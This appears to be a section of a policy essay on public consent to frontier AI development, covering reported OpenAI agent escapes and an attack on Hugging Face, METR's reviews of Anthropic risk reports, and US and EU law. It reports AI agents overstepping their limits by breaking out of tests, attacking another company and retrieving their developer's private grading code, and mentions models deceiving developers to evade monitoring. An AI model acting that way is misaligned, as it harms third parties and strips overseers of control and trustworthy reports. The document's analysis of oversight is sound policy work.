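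The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote this in September, so by his estimate the danger could arrive as early as March 2027.

Requiring a vote before every test would be a mistake, because developers find out what a model can do by testing it, and without testing the public would have less information to decide with. A legislature could instead approve classes of test, as the Cambridge council did with recombinant DNA experiments. For example, it could decide which models developers may test on a computer connected to the internet and which they must keep isolated.

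### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and their report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the company's announcement. They write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

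However, the investigators focused on one week and could not question the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. On 19 July, after that week, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). Agents that can change the computers their developer uses to test them arguably threaten human control more directly than agents that attack another company.

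METR wants investigations like this to become routine. According to The Decoder, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

Companies have published some incidents themselves. By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). This count is hard to interpret without the total number of runs, since 19 cases in 20,000 runs would be much more alarming than 19 in a billion. It also depends on how carefully a company searches its records, so a more honest company can appear more dangerous.

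Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has reviewed several of them, and its reviews show how much the public versions leave out. For a review in March 2026, METR received a version of one report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version.

In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR considered a survey about how Anthropic's staff used its models to be weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence. An ordinary reader therefore could not have found all these weaknesses alone.

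Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish criticism. The company removed nothing from METR's review, although it had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The terms have since improved. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), in October Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's and gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

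Landemore and Tang still don't think such evaluators can reassure a rival company or government, because the labs engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply. The same objection applies to reassuring the public. An evaluator can report that Anthropic has kept to its own limit, but not that people outside Anthropic would accept that limit.

### Twice as fast, for reasons readers cannot see

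METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff.

METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The range of uncertainty was roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a parliament took a year to pass a law, AI would progress as much in that year as it would have in 16 months to three years at the old rate.

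AP (2026) reported the headline finding to the general public, but the public could not check it because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, say that redactions existed, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. This redaction matters for public consent because a speed-up that will soon hit a bottleneck is much less frightening than one that will continue.

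Publishing the evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it all together. That uncertainty is also a reason to let more people examine the evidence, because readers lose more by relying on METR's judgment when the evidence allows more than one conclusion.

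### A doubt that did not reach the public

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for the speed of AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

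The public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it omitted the doubt. Someone who reads "not yet" may conclude that there is still time before the warning applies, but would conclude from "about two, and possibly more" that it may apply already.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks later. The same week, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

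### The case for secrecy

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious argument, and people who fear losing control of AI have particular reason to accept it. If Anthropic found a training method that doubled its speed of development and published it, every competitor could copy it, including those with weaker safeguards, and the public would have even less time to decide anything.

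Security is another good reason for secrecy, since a precise account of how an agent got into a hospital's computers would help criminals do the same. Secrecy can also lead to better oversight, because a company that had to publish everything an evaluator saw would probably show the evaluator less. METR itself acknowledges that disclosure rules could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

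But the same redactions can also protect profits and reputations. Anthropic lists commercial sensitivity among its reasons for withholding information, alongside the danger from malicious actors. Readers cannot tell which reason applies to a redacted paragraph. METR can say that the paragraph mattered, but it cannot overrule the company and publish it.

A developer could publish much of what the public needs to know while giving little help to rivals or criminals. This includes its risk estimate and how uncertain it is, whether it has crossed a warning threshold, how many test runs its incident list covers, and the three dates for every incident. Competitors could not have learned how to achieve the speedup from the private sentence about possibly exceeding a factor of two. At most, it might have encouraged them to try, but they could already read in the public version that the research was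 significantly faster.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so independent investigators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast, could then judge it for themselves. Publication would also reveal which evaluators are too friendly to the companies they investigate.

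The Hugging Face report is some evidence that this is possible. The investigators explained their methods but withheld their code and the instructions they gave AI models, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. This was an easier case, though, because descriptions of misbehaving agents reveal fewer trade secrets than data on how a company trains its models.

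Delaying publication might be enough for evidence that really would help rivals. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, most technical secrets should lose their value within about a year, and a company could then publish the evidence it had redacted. This would help historians and future regulators, but would come too late to inform a decision about the next model.

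A legislature could see the evidence sooner. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should read METR's full report and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A committee could meet in private, as committees that oversee spy agencies do, and tell the public whether the redactions were justified. Voters would still have to trust the committee, but they could vote its members out.

### Who decided to stop

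Companies also decided in private to slow down. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*). It then paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes the precautions it has adopted since, including a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

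Nobody should have to hold a vote before stopping something dangerous. If a chemical plant has a leak, the operator should close the valve immediately. Restarting is different, because the danger returns and there is usually time to ask first. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, which might have been long enough for a regulator to inspect the repairs and decide whether to allow a restart, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was ready.

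Anthropic announced its delay after deciding on it. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's assurance that no incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic had decided in November that its precautions were good enough, it could have started training then, before anyone outside the company had a chance to object.

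The delay also gave society little extra time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Other companies kept going, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research.

A slowdown in AI development long enough to matter would also need public authorization, because much of the harm would fall on patients waiting for cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

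### What the executives propose

In his September essay, Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it more time to deliberate. He proposes three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, as banks sometimes admit supervisors. "Democratic Coordination" would come next, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

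In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The word "democratic" in the step's name refers to the countries where the companies are based, not to how the companies would choose the limits. The embedded evaluators would check, report and advise, but could not stop a training run.

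Altman made the same pledge about evaluators within hours, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, replying, "Dario is right." According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the elected US government to support an international slowdown, though they, like everyone else, had no power to require one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A leading company could benefit from limits that stopped others from catching up. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the limits.

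In June, Amodei argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models and should require testing for risks including loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. If Congress passed such a law, elected politicians would have a binding say over the rules. For now, Anthropic follows a voluntary version that it can change.

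The second essay also rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely and adds that if it came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Both positions are reasonable enough for a legislature to debate, but for now whether Anthropic stops depends only on what the company itself believes.

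Altman and Brockman's proposal of 30 November gives outsiders even less power. They say society must decide how far superintelligence should go, but only the labs would agree on the limits. A citizen who thought a limit was too high could not appeal to any body with the power to lower it. The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

The choice of measure could matter as much as the limit itself, because a model might become more dangerous without predicting text any better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and offered to work with OpenAI. But he warned in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit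 based on it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had partly paused in August.

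## What the law lets the public know, influence and challenge

If the leading labs agreed on a perplexity limit, an outsider would have no right to see the evidence behind it, comment before it took effect or ask a court to overturn it. The *Aarhus Convention* (1998), a treaty on environmental decisions, gives all three rights to Europeans who live near a planned waste incinerator. More than 40 countries have joined the treaty, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, but the United States has not.

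### Three rights and one incinerator

Suppose a company applies for a permit to burn hazardous waste beside a river. The permitting authority has to tell people nearby early, "when all options are open", so that it can still refuse. Residents can read about the expected emissions, the likely effects and the main alternatives the company studied, with a non-technical summary. If a resident asks for more records, officials normally have to answer within a month, and the company cannot use commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions that matter for the environment.

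Members of the public can comment on a proposed permit in writing or at a hearing. The authority has to take "due account" of the comments and publish its decision with reasons. The *Aarhus Convention* lets people and environmental groups who think the authority broke the law challenge the permit before a court or another independent body. The challenge must not be prohibitively expensive, and the court or body can order a halt where appropriate.

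The rights depend on one another. The resident can use the emissions estimate to comment on the project, and her lawyer can use the published reasons to challenge the decision if the authority ignored her. But she has no veto. An authority can read 5,000 objections, answer them properly and still grant the permit. Governments may exempt projects that serve national defence, and they sometimes consult too late. EEB (2026), a collection of rulings on whether countries have obeyed the treaty, has a separate heading for participation after construction had started or finished.

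The treaty also forbids discrimination by citizenship or domicile, so a family downstream in the next country can take part. This partly addresses the problem of one country voting on a risk that everyone bears.

The Aarhus Convention does not cover the training of AI models. People living near a European data centre may get a say over its diesel generators, but not over the models trained inside it. The rights to take part and to sue over a project both depend on a public authority making a decision, which is a bigger obstacle to copying the treaty for AI. A developer of frontier AI usually needs no permit, so the public has no draft decision to comment on and courts have no final decision to review.

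### The European Union: reports to Brussels

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

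Nearly all of this information goes to the Commission's AI Office. The Act itself guarantees the public only a summary of the training data, which is useful to writers who suspect a company of copying their books but not to people worried about losing control of AI. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Developers who sign it also agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

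Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers are strong but discretionary, and a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

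Nearly 1,000 participants helped to draft the code of practice, but the EU does not consult anyone about particular models. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver argues that the Act leaves decisions about acceptable risk mainly to experts, and that campaign groups and affected communities take part unevenly, partly because they lack money. Unver is writing mostly about technical standards for uses such as hiring software, but the criticism is more serious for frontier models, because nobody can opt out of the risk.

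Developers have a stronger right to challenge the Commission's decisions than the people those decisions are supposed to protect. A developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to a national regulator, but cannot force the Commission to investigate a model.

Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market. If an American developer used a model only for its own research and never sold access to it, the Act might not apply at all.

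### California: reports to the public, with a gap for internal use

California requires developers to tell the public more than the EU does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the EU's reports to regulators with the public reports required by the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

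The company may publish this summary on the day of release, which gives people no time to respond. It may also remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than unexplained redactions, but no outsider can demand to see the full version.

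SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally without publishing a report on it. The company must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public learns almost nothing about internal use.

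Reports of dangerous incidents are confidential too. In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. The state guarantees the public only an annual report, starting in 2027, that combines incidents and leaves out names. The Aarhus Convention would require officials facing an imminent threat to tell the people at risk immediately.

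SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, or leads to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

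SB 53 may not cover some important models. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. In the same December essay in which he criticised perplexity, Jared Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic publishes safety reports anyway, but SB 53 does not require them for models below the threshold. From 2027, a state department must recommend changes every year to the definition of which models the law covers.

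Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. Staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks can themselves sue an employer that punishes them for warning the Attorney General, federal officials or the company's managers. This protection does not cover warning a journalist, although the people of Cambridge learned about Harvard's laboratory through such a warning.

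A Californian city also could not repeat what Cambridge did next. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. This is sensible in one respect, because a developer could hardly follow different rules in 480 cities. But San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can no longer set such rules itself, as Cambridge did in 1977, and its residents have gained no right to take part in the state's decisions in return.

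### New York: a shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds as SB 53 for computing power and revenue, and also requires safety frameworks and public reports on models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

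New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as Bot Mutiny notes in *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). If a developer discovered on 1 March 2027 that a model had escaped and injured someone, New York officials should know by 4 March and California officials by 16 March. Unless the company or an official disclosed the incident, the public might first learn of it about ten months later, from California's next annual report, which would not name the company.

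*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing these reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would help states without an AI office, but the reports would remain confidential. Illinois has a law similar to New York's that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these laws requires companies to consult the public before deploying a model.

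### When the government is the user

In the United States, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, such as a recommendation to cut off someone's disability benefits. Before using high-impact AI, an agency has to test it and write an impact assessment. Agencies also publish a yearly list of their AI uses.

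M-25-21 comes closer to Aarhus than the state laws do, because it tells agencies to seek feedback from the public and to offer people a human review and an appeal. But it qualifies both duties with "where appropriate" or similar words, and the agency judges what is appropriate. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements, and the memorandum gives nobody a new right to sue.

The rules exempt national security systems. A veteran can appeal if software wrongly rejects her claim, but the rules do not cover an army's far more dangerous decision to put a frontier model in charge of weapons. Even where the rules apply, they concern how the AI treats the people it assesses, and do not require an agency to ask whether its supplier might lose control of the next model.

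| Rules | What the public sees | What only officials see | Do they reach a developer's internal use? | Who can go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data, and some voluntary summaries of safety reports | Risk assessments and incident reports | Barely, if the model never reaches the market | Developers, against the Commission's decisions |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, and a risk summary by release day | Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries | Yes, but mostly in confidence | The Attorney General, and certain staff over retaliation |
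| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and reports on models | Incident reports | Yes, at least for incidents | The state's attorney general |
| M-25-21 | Yearly list of agencies' AI uses | Impact assessments, unless an agency publishes them | No | Nobody under the memorandum itself |

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three major proposals that would give the federal government more power over frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

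Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials could stop a dangerous model, but if they didn't act, its developer could release it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a slow or undecided regulator would delay the release. This is the biggest difference between the two bills because it determines what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe.

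The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see internal models that a rule about release would not cover, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it and President Trump signed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

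Requiring agency approval would create the public decision that AI law now lacks, but it would not necessarily let the public take part. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor, people whose interests it may affect can request a hearing and raise specific objections. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, normally keeps applications to approve medicines confidential and holds public meetings of its advisers on only some drugs.

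Secret approval is easier to defend for medicines, because each patient can still refuse the drug. A bill meant to secure public consent to frontier AI would need something like the hearings for nuclear reactors, with a published risk estimate and a right of appeal. This would slow approvals, and well-funded opponents could use the hearings to block safe models, as some have done with reactors.

### Going to court afterwards

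Without a right to challenge a decision beforehand, people depend on officials to act after something goes wrong. On 16 November 2026, 18 weeks after the main attack on Hugging Face ended, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with rights a whole community shares, as when a factory fouls a town's air.

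Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI thwarted his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

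The case has already given the public new information. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). People learned that the others existed only because an official had the power to demand answers.

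The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a judge counts violations. Bonta wants each of the two OpenAI organisations he is suing to pay $2,500 per violation of the unfair competition law. If a judge counted 80 violations by each, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

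Court orders could matter more than money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests future models. In the current American record, this is the closest thing to a way for the public to challenge an AI developer's decisions. But Bonta chose whether to bring the case and what to ask for. To sue over a public nuisance, an ordinary Californian would have to show that it had specially injured her, not just exposed her to the same risk as everyone else.

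The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

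The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. Its power over deception is a poor fit for the problem of consent, because a company that openly said its next model might escape could train it anyway without deceiving anyone. Unfairness fits better, because under the FTC's governing statute it covers practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. People cannot avoid a global risk. But the commissioners, and then the courts, would weigh the benefits against the danger without asking the people exposed to it.

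The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the companies' agents escaped, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI intended a closed test, but its agents reached the real internet, so the wording can be used to argue for or against the exemption. If the exemption applies, the EU will not be able to use its strongest powers in response to the kind of accident that prompted the investigations.

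### Can liability replace consent?

There is a good argument for relying on liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause. A developer usually knows its model better than any legislature or citizens' assembly. If the developer had to pay for all the damage from an accident, it would have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and the public would not have to understand the technology first. Society already relies partly on liability to control the danger from most products.

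The argument weakens as the possible damage grows. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a test with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the damage would be $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $100 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It would gain from running the test if it expected a profit of $20 billion, although the expected harm to society would be five times that profit.

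Insurance could narrow this gap if the law required it, but no insurer could cover a $10 trillion claim. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages when a small accident could easily have become an uninsurable one. The company would in effect pay in advance for catastrophes that no court could make it pay for later. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because it did little damage but involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI had failed to contain. The proposal works only if small accidents happen before large ones and judges can tell which were near misses.

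Even perfectly calculated damages or fines, like compensation paid in advance, would leave the people exposed to the risk unable to refuse it. Liability usefully supplements a public decision, particularly for harms that money can repair, but it cannot authorise an irreversible risk.

### Does the right to life oblige states to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international human rights law already requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction, before anyone is hurt. They rely partly on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could have irreversible consequences. The right to life also obliges a state to protect people's lives, as well as to refrain from killing them. Together,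 they argue, these rules mean that a government cannot wait for proof that AI is dangerous.

A European case supports the argument that states must protect people from known dangers. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried nearby slum houses and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act, and it stressed the public's right to information about such dangers. Governments have also received warnings about AI, some from the chief executives of AI companies.

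Everyone agreed that methane can explode, but Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, so their argument relies much more on the precautionary principle. Lawyers disagree about what that principle requires, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. Precaution can also support deploying AI sooner, since patients who might die waiting for a cure have a right to life too.

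A duty to regulate also does not require a government to consult the public, since the government could meet that duty by giving a competent agency strong powers and letting the agency decide in private. The right to life may explain why a state must not leave the decision to OpenAI or Anthropic, but it does not by itself give citizens a vote. The Istanbul judgment gives them slightly more, because people who have a right to know about a danger are better able to object to it.

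The right to life would be hardest to enforce in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. The country ratified the main treaty protecting that right, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1992. It declared at the same time that the treaty's main articles would not be directly enforceable in American courts, so a resident of San Francisco could not rely on them to stop a training run.

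## Proposals for obtaining consent before deployment

A San Franciscan who cannot go to court to stop a training run could still have a say if someone with authority asked her before it began. Political theorists, campaigners and a city council have suggested ways to do this, ranging from an ordinary vote by elected politicians to a consultation with hundreds of millions of people through chatbots. The proposals differ most in whether the result would be binding.

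### What to ask citizens and what to leave to experts

Ordinary citizens are a poor choice for diagnosing technical incidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, outside specialists spent days in the company's offices reconstructing the events of a single week. Citizens would first have had to learn to read the records, and the details they needed might also have helped criminals.

Citizens' assemblies are too slow to manage an emergency, but they can decide beforehand what officials may do in one. An assembly could, for example, let a regulator shut down any model for two weeks without prior approval, and require a public hearing before the model restarted. Officials could then act quickly within limits that citizens had already had time to discuss.

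Citizens are much better suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear, and for what benefits. They could set a condition, for example that no company may train a more capable model until outside evaluators have confirmed that people can shut down the current one even when it resists. This would be more useful than a numerical limit such as "no more than a one-in-10,000 chance of losing control", which would be almost impossible to apply because nobody can measure the risk that precisely.

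Citizens can also review what companies and officials have already done. OpenAI restarted its most capable models in October 2026 after an 11-day pause. A few months later, an assembly could have heard from the engineers and their critics and judged whether the company should have restarted without permission. Members would have needed help with the technical evidence, but jurors get similar help in a trial about a surgeon's negligence.

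### A vote in the legislature

The simplest proposal is for a legislature to bar companies from taking certain dangerous steps without its approval. A developer that wanted to train a model beyond a stated level of capability would apply, a committee would hear evidence, and the legislature would vote. The decision would bind every company in the country, and courts could enforce it.

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, tried a local version in November 2026. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to ban the distribution and deployment of superintelligence. *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) reports that the ban covered technology "vastly outperforming any human" in intelligence and able to improve itself. As the headline suggests,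 some people mocked the ban, since nobody was about to deploy a superintelligence in Bloomington, but it was meant to prompt other governments to act.

Bloomington's mayor, Kerry Thomson, vetoed a ban on AI superintelligence over concerns about enforcement, the city's legal authority, privacy and the local innovation economy (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The council needed at least six votes to override the veto on 2 December.

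Some of Thomson's objections would be weaker against a national law. Congress has much more authority over companies than a city does, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide, so officials would not have to inspect people's laptops. The ban may have been futile, but Bloomington's process was better than the way most decisions about frontier AI are made. Elected officials voted in public on a specific question, Thomson, who had the power to stop them, gave her reasons, and they had a chance to overrule her.

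Legislatures are often slow, but they can set themselves a deadline. Suppose Congress had 60 days to vote on each application. If applications were approved whenever Congress missed the deadline, a deadlocked Congress would approve every model. If they were refused instead, 41 senators could block every model by filibustering, unless the law exempted these votes. Refusal is still the better default for a step that nobody could reverse, provided the law covers only a few such steps.

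A citizens' assembly is also harder for companies to influence than a legislature, which is one of the best reasons to involve one. Companies can lobby legislators for years and donate to their campaigns, but assembly members are chosen by lot, so nobody knows in advance who they will be.

### A referendum

In a referendum, voters decide for themselves. A government can call one, as Austria's did over Zwentendorf, and in about half of American states citizens can force a vote by collecting enough signatures. *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) reports that voters in Missouri and Montana added a fundamental right to direct democracy to their constitutions in November 2026. Voters in other states rejected proposals to restrict ballot initiatives.

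The United States has no national referendums, but a vote in California could bind both OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco. Such a vote would probably come late. Unless the state calls a special election, citizens' initiatives there go on the ballot only at November general elections, so the next chance is in November 2028.

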